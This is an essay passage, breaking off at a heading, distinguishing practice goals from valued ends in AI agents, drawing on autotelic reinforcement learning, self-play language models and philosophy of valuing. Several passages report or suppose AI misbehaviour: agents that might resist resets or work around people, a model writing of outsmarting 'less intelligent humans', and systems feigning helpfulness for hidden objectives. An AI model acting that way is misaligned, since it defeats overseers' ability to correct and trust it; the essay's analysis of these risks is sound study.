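# Practice goals and valued ends: two senses in which an AI agent has a goal

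## Two things meant by an agent's goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. People who write about agents use the word "goal" in two senses, which a human example can illustrate. A first-aid trainee works hard to revive a mannequin. She pushes on its chest, keeps count and sends a classmate for the defibrillator, though in a minute the instructor will reset the mannequin for the next trainee. In the street outside, a medic does the same things to revive a man who has collapsed. The medic wants the man to live, but nobody in the classroom wants the mannequin to live.

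The trainee has a practice goal, which is a goal an agent takes on because trying to reach it builds skill, whether the agent or someone else chose it. The medic has a valued end, which is an outcome an agent pursues because the outcome matters to it.

Machine-learning researchers call an AI system an autotelic agent if it chooses its own goals while it learns and rewards itself for reaching them. Such a system may choose a goal without valuing it, just as the trainee would not care what became of the mannequin even if she had picked the exercise herself.

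### Effort, feeling and the mannequin

The trainee may well try as hard as the medic does, because simulation instructors try hard to keep trainees from only going through the motions. They ask trainees to accept a "fiction contract", which *Infant Trauma Management in the Emergency Department*, a description of one such exercise, defines as an agreement to proceed as if the simulation were real while acknowledging that it is not. Pico, Evain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Realism to Learner Engagement* that this agreement lets learners engage fully despite the mannequin's limitations. They also argue that instructors should design an exercise around what it is supposed to teach, and treat realism as one tool among others.

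She may also be upset when the mannequin "dies". Khanduja, Bould and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Unexpected Death in a Simulation Scenario on Skill Retention*, ran a randomised trial with residents, doctors in specialist training, at two Canadian universities. Each resident led a team through a simulated cardiac arrest. The researchers had decided beforehand whether the mannequin would survive, whatever the resident did. Three months later the residents handled a second arrest, and raters who did not know which group each resident was in scored their crisis management on a scale from 6 to 42. Both groups averaged 29.4. But immediately after the first scenario, anxiety scores (on a scale from 20 to 80) were 7.4 points higher in the group whose mannequin died, and negative emotions were stronger too.

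The skill result needs some caution because only 46 residents entered that analysis, and two earlier trials with medical students had disagreed, one finding that a simulated death harmed later performance and the other finding no effect. The distress is more informative. Khanduja and colleagues suggest that participants took the death as a reflection on their own performance and looked for what they had done wrong. If so, the residents were upset about their competence, and the mannequin's death mattered to them only as a sign of it. Strong feeling about an outcome is therefore poor evidence that the outcome is a valued end.

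### Some terms

Philosophers distinguish final ends, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental ends, which it pursues as a means to something else. The medic wants the ambulance to come quickly, but only because she wants the man to live. The ambulance's arrival is an instrumental end, and the man's survival may be a final one. Both are valued ends, since the medic needs each outcome itself to come about.

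A practice goal, such as reviving a mannequin to gain skill, differs somewhat from an ordinary instrumental end. An ambulance that almost arrives is no use to a medic, but a trainee may learn as much from almost reviving a mannequin as from reviving it. She builds skill through the attempt, and the outcome gives her something to aim for and a way to judge how she did. The Canadian trial fits this account loosely. Khanduja and colleagues note that they tested only endings fixed in advance, and that trainees might well learn the wrong lesson from a mannequin that "survives" bad treatment.

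Most of the relevant work on machines uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a system learns through trial and error to collect more reward. A reward is a numerical score for what just happened. A policy is the rule that selects the next action given the current situation. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting situation to a stopping point, after which the experimenter usually resets the world, much as the instructor resets the mannequin. Training is the period when experience changes the policy, and deployment is the period when people use the system. The two can overlap, and the legal definition reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) covers systems that keep adapting after deployment.

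Reinforcement learning also has a founding assumption that, read literally, leaves no room for a distinction between the two senses of "goal". The online study notes *Reinforcement Learning* treat this assumption, the reward hypothesis, as a core axiom of the field. Under this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of reward. If the trainee gets a point for a revived mannequin and the medic gets a point for a living patient, then on this view their goals are of exactly the same kind. The hypothesis works as an engineering convention, but a reward only determines which behaviour training will strengthen. It doesn't settle whether anything matters to the resulting system, and rival theories of valuing imply different answers to that question.

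### Why a system would choose its own goals

Engineers usually train one system on many goals by choosing the goals in advance and supplying a reward for each, as Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) describe in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. This works when the engineers know what the system should be able to do after training.

A fixed list of goals works badly when the aim is a broad repertoire of skills in a world that nobody has catalogued. There are too many possible goals for any system to master them all. Some are trivial and others are impossible. Some are achieved now and then by luck, so further practice teaches nothing, and others can be learned only after the system has mastered something simpler. Which goals fall into which group depends on what the system can already do, and that changes as it learns, so a list fixed at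 the outset will soon be out of date.

Colas and colleagues therefore start from a different problem, in which an agent in an open-ended environment has no predefined goal and must acquire a repertoire of skills. They define a skill as a goal together with a policy for reaching it, so the agent needs goals to learn any skills and has to find its own. They take the child as their example, who invents problems and judges for herself whether she has solved them. The same thinking persists in newer systems built on language models. *HERAKLES* (2025), which presents one such system, describes autotelic agents as generating, selecting and training on their own goals for continuous self-improvement.

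This is a rationale for practice goals. Each goal is justified by what the agent will learn from attempting it, and the argument does not require the agent to care whether a given block ends up on a given shelf.

### Four things called "the goal"

In a common kind of test in this literature, a robot arm learns to move blocks around a table. At least four things in such a project are called "the goal".

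1. The target of this attempt, for instance the red block at a certain spot near the edge. The policy receives a code for the target as one of its inputs, and the target lapses when the episode ends.
2. The reward for reaching the target. A goal-achievement function scores how far the arm has got, perhaps giving one point if the block lies within a set distance of the spot and nothing otherwise. Colas and colleagues formally define a goal as the target's code and this function taken together.
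3. The rule that picks targets, or goal sampler. It may favour targets of middling difficulty, or targets on which the arm's success rate has lately been changing. Colas and colleagues describe such rules as ways of getting the largest long-term improvement in performance.
4. The designers' purpose. When Colas and colleagues write of "our end goal", they mean that people should be able to interact with a trained agent, set it goals and test its abilities. This goal belongs to the researchers.

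An agent can miss its practice goal in an episode and still advance an end its designers value. Suppose the arm drops the red block short of the spot. It has missed its target and earned no reward, but the attempt may have improved its grip. The goal sampler exists to bring about this sort of improvement, and the designers never cared where the red block went. Suppose instead that the arm now succeeds every time. A sampler that follows improvement will switch to other targets, because the arm has nothing left to learn from this one. By contrast, medics who have become good at saving patients still care whether their patients survive.

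The European Commission's guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) summarises the distinction. Objectives are internal to the system, and a developer may encode them directly or an observer may infer them from behaviour. The intended purpose is external and includes the setting in which people are supposed to use the system. This distinction helpfully separates the designers' purpose from everything else, but it groups the target, the reward and the goal sampler together. An objective inferred from behaviour could also be either a practice goal or a valued end, and an observer could confuse the two, just as someone who saw only the trainee's hands would infer that she wanted to save the mannequin.

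An agent might also have practice goals at one level and a valued end at another. The trainee does not care about the mannequin, but she may care a lot about being able to save a life. Similarly, an artificial agent could be indifferent to every block on the table and still value its own improvement, if it is the kind of system that can value anything. The fact that its targets are practice goals therefore does not prove that it has no valued ends.

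### What depends on the difference

Saying that an agent chooses its own goals suggests a good deal of independence, but the engineering often supports much less. Colas and colleagues discuss Agent57, a game-playing program in which a mechanism selects, at the start of each training episode, how to weigh two kinds of reward against each other. Its developers did not speak of goals, and they presented the mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that one can read the weighting as a goal and count the mechanism as part of the agent, and that Agent57 is then autotelic, meaning that it chooses its own goals. If a program can gain self-chosen goals when we redraw its boundary, with no change to its code, then self-chosen goals in this sense cannot be strong evidence of self-determination.

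The same caution applies to agents built on language models, which can write new tasks for themselves in plain English. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) accept that such an agent's immediate goals are always constrained by its implementation or by its system prompt, the standing instructions its developers supply. They aim for an agent that *appears* to choose its own goals. Similarly, a trainee who picks tonight's exercise from the instructor's shelf makes a real choice, but she doesn't decide what first-aid training is for.

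The difference also affects what an agent may do after training. Trainees who practise on mannequins do not seek out mannequins after the course. If an agent's goals were only for practice, we would expect it to finish training with abilities and wait for someone to supply a target, which is the use Colas and colleagues have in mind. An agent that had come to value an outcome it practised might keep pursuing it unasked, and might work around people who got in the way.

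A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which sense applies. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen copies of an agent thirty hours each on a simulated island, with no assigned task. The agent was built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers reset the island every hour, and only the agents' written notes carried over. The agents stacked towers, laid out patterns, bowled with a rock and set themselves records to beat. Afterwards the researchers gave them four tasks and compared them with thirteen copies that had blank notes. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the newcomers. They also did better on two of the other tasks, but the two groups scored about the same at building the tallest single tower.

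So the self-set goals built skill, as practice goals should. Yet Cloos and colleagues describe many of the activities as "pursued for their own sake". In one transcript, an agent that knew the reset would soon erase a field of scattered blocks took a last walk through it and said goodbye. I would give the transcripts little weight if they were the only evidence, because a language model learns from human writing, which contains many goodbyes, and the researchers had also given these agents a file describing them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues claim only a behavioural account of play and do not identify the mechanisms behind it.

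They do warn that this kind of self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken human oversight. The hourly reset illustrates the concern. If the towers are practice goals, the agents lose nothing in a reset as long as their notes survive. The same is true if the agents value the activity of building rather than the towers, which is what Cloos and colleagues mean by "for their own sake". But if the towers themselves are valued ends, every reset destroys something the agents value, and an agent that could prevent the next reset would have a reason to do so.

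## Goals as practice targets in training

To practise anything, an agent needs a target and a way to tell how close it came. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair of these, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is the target's code and R_g is the goal-achievement function, which measures how close the agent came.

For the red block near the edge of the table, z_g might be a pair of coordinates. R_g can be one point when the block reaches the spot and zero otherwise. A designer who wants a finer signal can use the negative distance to the spot, so that the score rises as the block gets closer. Some systems instead use pictures of the desired result as codes, and others use sentences such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", for which the goal-achievement function returns yes or no.

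A single function can score every goal because it takes the goal's code as an input. The policy also takes the code as an input, so researchers call it goal-conditioned. The same network can push the block left when given one code and right when given another.

This definition covers both practice goals and valued ends. We could also write the medic's end as a pair, with a code for the man on the pavement and a function that returns 1 if he lives. A goal is a practice goal because of how training uses it, which shows in three ways. The system can treat a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. It may stop choosing a goal once it can reach it. When training ends, people supply the goals.

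### The training loop

Colas and colleagues describe a general procedure for autotelic agents. It starts with an empty memory and an untrained policy, then repeats the following steps, illustrated here with the robot arm.

1. Observe. A new episode starts, and the arm's sensors register where the blocks lie.
2. Sample a goal. The goal sampler picks a code, say the one for the spot near the edge.
3. Act. The policy receives this code along with each new observation and moves the arm until the episode ends.
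4. Store. The memory keeps each step as a situation, an action and the situation that followed.
5. Relabel. The system draws a batch of old steps from memory and attaches a goal code to each. This need not be the goal the arm was aiming at.
6. Compute the reward. The goal-achievement function scores each step against the code it now carries.
7. Update. The system adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high scores become more likely under that code. It can also adjust the codes, the goal-achievement function and the goal sampler.

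In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, engineers fix the range of possible goals and the scoring in advance, and the agent chooses from that range. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic even if it only chooses among goals that engineers have defined.

The order of the steps matters. At step 4, the system stores only a record of events, with no goal or score. It works out whether an attempt succeeded later, at steps 5 and 6, and the result depends on which goal it attaches.

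### Turning failures into successes

The idea of learning about one goal from an attempt at another goes back at least to the early 1990s. The best-known version takes its name from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which illustrates it with a hockey player who shoots and misses to the right. A standard learning algorithm would learn little except that this sequence of actions does not score. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. So the system replays the episode as if the target had been where the puck went, and records a success.

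This is legitimate because the goal affects only what the player does. The puck slides the same way whatever the player was aiming at, so the record still accurately shows what those actions cause. The method works only if the learning algorithm can learn from actions chosen for other reasons and the system can score any situation against any goal. A single goal-achievement function that takes the code as an input helps with the scoring.

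The clearest numbers come from a toy problem with a row of switches, each on or off. Every episode has a random starting pattern and a random target pattern, and each action flips one switch. The learner receives −1 at every step until the patterns match. A person would flip the switches that differ, but the learner doesn't start with that rule and has only the rewards to go on. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so the learner will almost never reach the target by luck, and a reward that is always −1 gives it nothing to learn from.

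Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a standard algorithm on this problem with and without relabelling. It solved rows of up to 13 switches without relabelling and easily solved rows of up to 50 with it. A row of 13 has 8,192 patterns. Every failed episode ends in some pattern, and treating that pattern as the goal turns the episode into a success. The policy learns which flips lead to which patterns, and eventually it can reach targets it has never reached before. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and ran the resulting policies on a physical arm. They describe relabelling as crucial to making training possible on these tasks.

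When the robot arm puts the block in the wrong place, it is right to replay the attempt with that place as the goal and record it as a success, because that place was as good a target as the one originally sampled. The medic may also learn a great deal from a failed attempt, but if the man dies, nobody can replay the attempt with a different goal and count it as a success.

Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that relabelling can be useful even when people care about just one outcome, because a system may learn a single task more easily if it trains on many. They also keep a copy of each attempt under its original goal, where it still counts as a failure. So relabelling shows only that the system is using the substitute goals for practice, not that nobody wants any of the goals.

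### Choosing goals by learning progress

The loop does not specify how the sampler should choose goals. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) bases the choice on the agent's own rate of improvement. Its simulated arm faces two cubes and can attempt four families of goals: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. The algorithm, also called CURIOUS, first chooses a family and then draws a goal from it at random.

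To choose a family, the agent needs an estimate of how well it is doing. In about one episode in ten it tests itself on a family picked at random, leaving out the random noise that it otherwise adds to its movements. Its learning progress on a family, LP, is its success rate over the last 300 of these tests minus its success rate over the 300 before that. The chance of choosing family i is then

p_i = e/N + (1 − e) × |LP_i| / (|LP_1| + … + |LP_N|)

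where N is the number of families and e is the share of choices that the algorithm leaves to chance. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change counts, so a fall weighs as much as a rise.

Here is an invented example with three families and e = 0.2. The chances do not quite add up to 1 because of rounding.

| | Reach | Push | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: change in success rate | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0 to 0 |
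| Chance of selection | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: change in success rate | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of selection | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Round 3: change in success rate | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Chance of selection | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In round 1 every family gets 0.2/3, or about 0.07, from the random share. Only pushing has changed, so it also gets the remaining 0.8, for a total of about 0.87. Reaching and stacking are each left with a chance of about 0.07, reaching because the agent has mastered it and stacking because the agent still can't do it.

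By round 2, practice has raised the agent's success rate at pushing to 95%, where it has levelled off. Its learning progress on pushing is now zero, so the chance of choosing pushing drops from 0.87 to 0.07. Meanwhile, a few randomly chosen attempts at stacking have succeeded, and the agent now practises mostly stacking. It would never have tried stacking again if it didn't choose some goals at random.

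In round 3 the agent has practiced stacking so much that it has got worse at pushing. Neural networks are prone to this because training on one task can overwrite what they learned on another. Pushing has fallen by 0.20 and stacking has risen by 0.20, so they split the 0.8 equally. If the formula counted only gains, pushing would have stayed at 0.07 even as the agent got worse at it.

The setting that Colas and colleagues used, e = 0.4, gives a weaker preference. In round 1 it would yield chances of 0.13, 0.73 and 0.13. The example leaves out two problems. If no success rate changes, the formula divides by zero, so a programmer has to supply a fallback, such as choosing at random. Success rates also vary by chance. A goal that the agent achieves half the time whatever it does would typically show a change of three or four percentage points between one set of 300 tests and the next. That hardly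 matters beside a real gain of 20 points, but once the other success rates have levelled off, the formula would assign a good deal of practice on the basis of chance variation.

In the runs that Colas and colleagues show, the arm always learned reaching first and pushing second, while the order in which it learned lifting and stacking varied with early luck. In one run, the arm got worse at lifting after about 80,000 episodes, and the sampler then selected lifting for practice again.

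Because the researchers could not trigger forgetting at will, they also simulated a sensing fault. Partway through training, they shifted the arm's perception of one cube by 0.05 units, the full margin of error allowed for a successful push. Performance on that family of goals collapsed. Agents that chose goals by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier overall performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random. There were ten runs of each kind, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. Learning progress also helped more as the researchers added impossible goals, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach, because agents that chose at random kept wasting attempts on them.

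These experiments test whether the sampler makes training efficient, and it does. For the question of what kind of goal this is, the formula itself is more informative. It responds only to *changes* in ability. A mastered goal and an impossible one get equal priority, and so do a skill that is improving and one that is decaying at the same speed. Someone who cared about cubes being in the right place would rank these cases very differently. (Whether learning progress could itself be something the agent values is a separate question.)

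An agent's dropping a goal it has mastered shows little by itself, because people also stop practising what they do well, including things they care about. An experienced medic may skip the refresher course on chest compressions and still run to the next patient. In CURIOUS, however, the agent pursues a goal of its own accord only when it chooses that goal for practice. Once pushing loses its priority as an exercise, nothing else in the system leads the arm to push cubes.

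### Other ways of choosing

Some samplers don't follow learning progress. The simplest chooses uniformly, giving each goal the same chance throughout. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose the target patterns for their switches this way. In the example above, a uniform sampler would give pushing a one-in-three chance in all three rounds. So an agent can have practice goals that keep the same priority however good it becomes at them.

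Other samplers choose goals of intermediate difficulty, on the theory that the agent learns most from what it can do some of the time. These samplers also drop mastered goals, but they handle luck poorly. As Colas and colleagues point out in their survey, a goal may have a middling success rate because the agent is still learning it, or because the environment sometimes makes it impossible. Practice is pointless in the second case, but a sampler that uses only the success rate cannot distinguish it from the first. Measuring learning progress helps, since the success rate on a goal that depends on luck stays roughly flat. At least one system multiplies learning progress by the failure rate, so that a goal gets the most practice when the agent is both bad at it and changing quickly. Another sampler spreads its choices evenly over all levels of difficulty, including easy ones, and the survey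 reports that this seems to give more stable training and better results on complex tasks.

Novelty-based samplers favour outcomes that the agent has rarely produced. A goal therefore loses priority as it becomes familiar, which could in principle happen before the agent can reach it reliably.

These rules differ on when to drop a goal, but they are all based on success rates, changes in success rates, or counts of past outcomes, and not on how good achieving the goal would be.

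In hierarchical reinforcement learning, by contrast, an upper policy sets targets for a lower one to score well on some larger task. To get through a maze, for instance, the upper policy might send the lower one to a certain doorway. Colas and colleagues note that such agents usually choose their subgoals to serve higher-level goals that an engineer has imposed. The doorway is then an instrumental end, like the arrival of the medic's ambulance. So whether the targets a system picks for itself are practice goals depends on what it picks them for.

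### People take over the choice

The robot system in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018), which worked from camera images, is a clear early example of practice followed by use. The robot was meant to carry out whatever a user asked for, without knowing the requests in advance, so it first set itself goals in what the paper calls a "practice" phase.

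Images make this difficult because comparing two pictures pixel by pixel is a poor guide to how much the scenes differ. A block that has moved by its own width can change as many pixels as one that has moved across the whole table. Nair and colleagues therefore first collected images while the robot moved at random, and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. They used this list as the goal code.

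In the practice phase, the system generated an imagined scene by drawing a code at random from the range that the autoencoder had learned. The robot then tried to bring that scene about, and its reward rose as the code of the camera image approached the code of the imagined scene. When the system replayed old attempts, it relabelled them with new goals, half taken from situations that the robot had reached later in the same episode and half from newly imagined scenes. In the test phase, a user supplied a picture of the desired result, the autoencoder converted it into a code, and the policy used that code as its goal.

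Nair and colleagues report that this method substantially outperformed earlier ones on tasks with image input and was efficient enough to train a physical robot. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) identifies a weakness in the method, which assumes that the robot can reach any scene in its collection at any time. For example, if the table held a red block yesterday but holds only a blue cup today, the robot may imagine a scene with the red block and set itself a goal it can't reach.

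The handover is easy because the user's code goes into the same input as the imagined ones. The policy receives a situation and a code, with no information about where the code came from. The same was true in CURIOUS, where the researchers took over after every 950 episodes of training. They froze the policy, gave the arm goals of their own choosing and recorded its success rate. The agent learned nothing from these tests.

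Colas and colleagues want people to set goals for trained agents, but they do not regard those goals as the purpose of training. They treat performance on tasks that people set as a proxy for what they would really like to measure, and warn against making it the explicit objective of the learning phase. They compare agents to humans, whose early exploration is not aimed at any particular later task. On this view, a practice goal builds general abilities that people find uses for afterwards, rather than preparing the agent for something specific that a user will want.

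The survey's procedure allows this handover, because at the end it returns the policy, the goal-achievement function and the space of possible goals, but not the goal sampler. An engineer could still leave the sampler running, and the agent would then keep setting itself practice goals. Whoever deploys an autotelic agent therefore decides whether it stops choosing its own goals after training.

### Language models that set their own problems

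Much of the recent work on self-set goals concerns language models rather than robots, and the goals are problems to solve. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both as a proposer, which writes problems, and as a solver, which tries to answer them.

The problems are about short Python programs. For a program that doubles a number, the solver may have to work out what the program returns for 3, find an input for which it returns 6, or reconstruct the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. The system can check each answer by running a program. These problems still fit the goal pair, with the text of the problem as the code and the check as the goal-achievement function. Zhao and colleagues gave the system one starting example, a program that returns its input. They gave it no human-written problems, although the underlying model had already learned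 from a great deal of human writing.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts at the problem. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate. With eight attempts, a problem solved seven times earns the proposer 0.125, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved once earns 0.875.

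Zhao and colleagues say that their proposer learns to maximise the model's own learning progress, and that problems of moderate difficulty get the highest reward. Neither description quite fits the formula. It uses the success rate at one moment, not the change over time, so it does not measure progress. It also gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost always gets wrong. The proposer is therefore a difficulty-seeking sampler that strongly favours hard problems, and like others of that kind, it can favour problems whose outcome depends on luck. If a program returns either true or false, a solver that guesses will be right about half the time, and the proposer will receive a reward of about 0.5 for a problem that may teach nothing. The system rejects programs that give different outputs when it runs them twice, which removes one source of luck but does not prevent lucky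 guesses.

The training still worked well. It raised the average score of a code-specialised version of the open model Qwen2.5, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics. Coding rose by 5.0 points and mathematics by 15.2, even though the model had practised only on programs. The previous best model of this size and type, which had trained on problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at fourteen billion. A different model, Llama 3.1, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that used human-curated problems.

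Zhao and colleagues tested how much of this gain comes from the model learning to choose its problems. They used the general-purpose version of the seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after training with the full method. When they trained only the solver, and prompted the model for new problems without rewarding it for good ones, it still reached 45.4, keeping about four-fifths of the gain. The other 1.4 points may be real, but a difference of that size between two versions of a training run is weak evidence. On these figures, most of the gain came from practice, and learning to choose what to practise added little.

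The two rewards also show how little it matters whether any given problem gets solved. The model gets a higher reward as solver when it answers a problem correctly, but its reward as proposer rises the more often it gets the problem wrong, as long as it succeeds at least once. This arrangement makes sense only because nobody needs the answers, and a good problem is one the model can learn from.

*Absolute Zero* lacks some of the marks of practice found in robotics, however. It has no hindsight relabelling, so a wrong answer stays wrong and the solver loses half a point. It also doesn't discard mastered problems. The proposer earns nothing for writing one, but the system stores every valid problem and reuses stored problems whenever it runs short of new ones. The handover to people is as clear as in the robot experiments, since the final tests use problems that people wrote, including questions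 from mathematics competitions.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama-based version wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and take it as a sign that such systems still need oversight. A single sentence is hard to interpret. If the model wrote it while proposing problems, it may be only a florid description of the task, because a proposer earns its reward by stumping a solver. But it shows that a system given only exercises can produce text that reads like a statement of purpose.

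Later systems have kept the two roles and varied the proposer's reward. *SPADE* (2026), itself one of these systems, describes several others. R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model and rewards the one that sets the problems when the other is uncertain, as measured by how much its repeated answers agree. Self-Questioning Language Models starts with only a topic, treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and rewards the proposer for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. Neither method checks answers against an outside source, which allows a wider range of problems but means that a common mistake can be treated as correct. R-Zero's gains also level off after a few rounds, so a model that sets its own exercises doesn't necessarily keep improving.

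In the set-up that *Survive or Collapse* (2026) analyses, the proposer tries only to make its problems as difficult as possible for the current solver. A separate filter selects which problems the solver trains on. The proposer therefore has only part of the choice of goals, much as trainees would if they invented exercises and an instructor crossed out the useless ones.

Most of this work has been in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answers, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes. That paper tries to extend the method to detecting false statements in a model's output. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) apply self-play to pretraining, the stage at which a language model first learns to predict text. One network earns reward for generating sequences at the limit of what another can predict, and neither is trained on natural data.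 Cowsik and Dolev then test whether the second network gets better at predicting natural data as this practice goes on. They present the work as a proof of concept. It is also about as pure a case of practice as possible, since the sequences are of no interest except as something to learn from.

In CURIOUS, the robot's goal sampler is a few lines of arithmetic outside the policy, so an engineer can delete it after training. When one language model both sets the problems and solves them, there is no separate sampler to delete. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model to turn practical problems into mathematical ones that standard software can solve, presents the finished model's ability to do both as an advantage. People can stop asking such a model for new problems, but it will still be able to set them, because the same network does both jobs.

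## Goals as ends the agent values

In CURIOUS, the robot system that chooses goals by learning progress, a programmer can point to the lines of code that make pushing a cube a practice goal. Nobody can point to the part of a medic that makes a man's survival a valued end. What other people can observe is how his survival bears on what she does, so a working definition has to start there. An outcome is one of an agent's valued ends if it meets four conditions:

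1. The agent's behaviour depends on whether the outcome obtains, and not only on a signal that it does.
2. The agent acts as it does because the action promotes the outcome.
3. The outcome keeps its weight from one situation to another.
4. The outcome counts when the agent makes choices about its own future, including its own training.

### Why each condition is there

Every agent learns about the world through signals, so the first condition can't demand direct contact with the outcome. It concerns what the agent does when the signal and the outcome come apart. A medic watches the heart monitor, but if she finds that it is replaying a recording, she ignores it and feels for a pulse. The robot that Nair and colleagues trained earned its reward for making the camera image resemble an imagined scene. Suppose someone had propped a photograph of that scene in front of the camera. The reward would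 have gone up although no block had moved, and nothing in the training would have favoured pushing the photograph aside. (An agent might also value a signal for its own sake, as people sometimes want a feeling. The signal is then the outcome, and the condition applies to it.)

The second condition excludes side effects. Practice wears down a robot arm's gears as reliably as it moves blocks, but the arm does not move in order to wear them down. Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses a similar idea to separate two kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, a system learns to match correct answers supplied with its training examples. A network trained this way to copy recordings of a person moving blocks might get the red block to its spot, but training would have corrected its movements whenever they departed from the recording, wherever the block ended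 up. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the results of a system's outputs. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. His argument suggests that machines can meet the second condition, but it doesn't show that every trained policy does, because a policy may keep making a movement out of habit after the movement has stopped working.

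An outcome's weight is how much it counts against the other things the agent is after. An outcome can keep its weight without always coming first. A medic may leave one patient for another who is bleeding faster, though the first man's life matters to her as much as it did before. In CURIOUS, by contrast, pushing cubes lost its priority although nothing about the cubes had changed. Shea gives a more general reason to require stable weights in *Representation and Agency*. He argues that the more complex the mechanisms that control behaviour become, the greater the danger that a system will undermine with one action what it was trying to achieve with another. A person who wants both food and social status often has to choose in a way that reflects how important each is, which is possible only if the importance of each doesn't shift at random. People do change their minds, and a campaigner who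 stops believing in her cause still valued it while she believed in it. The third condition rules out only changes of weight that have nothing to do with the outcome or with what it leads to.

To illustrate the fourth condition, suppose a hospital offers its medics a course that prevents burnout by making them indifferent to whether their patients live. A medic might have good reasons to take it. But if she values her patients' lives, the likely effect on her patients is a reason against the course, even if she decides to take it. A trainee who hears that next week's exercise will use a different mannequin has no comparable reason against the change.

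A dog waiting at the door for its owner may well meet the other three conditions, but it probably cannot make choices about what sort of dog to become, as the fourth requires. Anyone who finds this too strict could drop the fourth condition, but the weaker notion would make it hard to distinguish a value from a stubborn craving.

Instrumental ends also meet the conditions, although their weight, unlike that of final ends, depends on further outcomes. A medic who has called an ambulance needs the ambulance itself, not just a text message saying it has arrived. She calls because calling will bring it, and she would object to a new rule that stopped her from calling one in future. If the man she called it for gets up and walks away unhurt, the ambulance no longer matters, but that is because of what its arrival would now lead to, so the third condition still holds.

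The difference matters when a machine behaves well only as a means to something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned internal objectives may look helpful because aligned behaviour is instrumentally useful to it. Such a system might value being helpful the way a medic values the ambulance, and lose interest in being helpful once that no longer served its objectives.

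### Wanting, valuing and caring

People can want things they don't value at all. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they want but want it more strongly than they value it.

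Watson therefore distinguishes two systems in a person. The valuational system produces judgements about what is best to do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever moves the person to act. The two overlap a great deal, because valuing something involves being inclined to pursue it, but they can conflict. They are not distinguished by *what* the person wants, since someone can have the same desire to eat because she is hungry, because she needs nourishment or because eating is pleasant.

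He admits that this makes valuing hard to define in terms of behaviour. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as making up a good and defensible life. He also admits that few people have worked these out.

The four conditions work for the squash player because his desire is gone by the time he has showered, and he would not train himself to lose his temper. A lasting desire is harder to classify. Watson sees no reason why a person could not be estranged from a desire that persists for years, and gives the example of a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil.

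In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Harry Frankfurt (2005) describes caring about something as wanting to go on wanting it, at least until one has achieved it. If the desire starts to fade, a person who cares regards this as a lapse and tries to revive it. For example, a medic who cared about her patients and noticed that she was becoming callous would try to do something about it. Frankfurt's example of not caring is an idle wish to flick away a crumb. The person is willing to act on the wish but would not mind if it disappeared.

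Caring about something in this sense usually goes together with judging it valuable, but a person can do either without the other. Frankfurt points out that people recognise many things as valuable without taking any interest in them, and that parents love children in whom they see no particular merit. Watson's valuing is a judgement about what is worth pursuing, whereas Frankfurt's caring is a commitment to keep pursuing it.

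Frankfurt also denies that every desire gives a person a goal. If he suddenly felt a desire to kill his beloved son, he says, killing his son would not become one of his goals, because he would reject the desire entirely. On his account, only agents that can accept or reject what moves them have goals. An insect that dodges a swatting hand behaves intelligently, since it adjusts its escape to the circumstances, but Frankfurt's account implies that it has no ends.

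### Four cases

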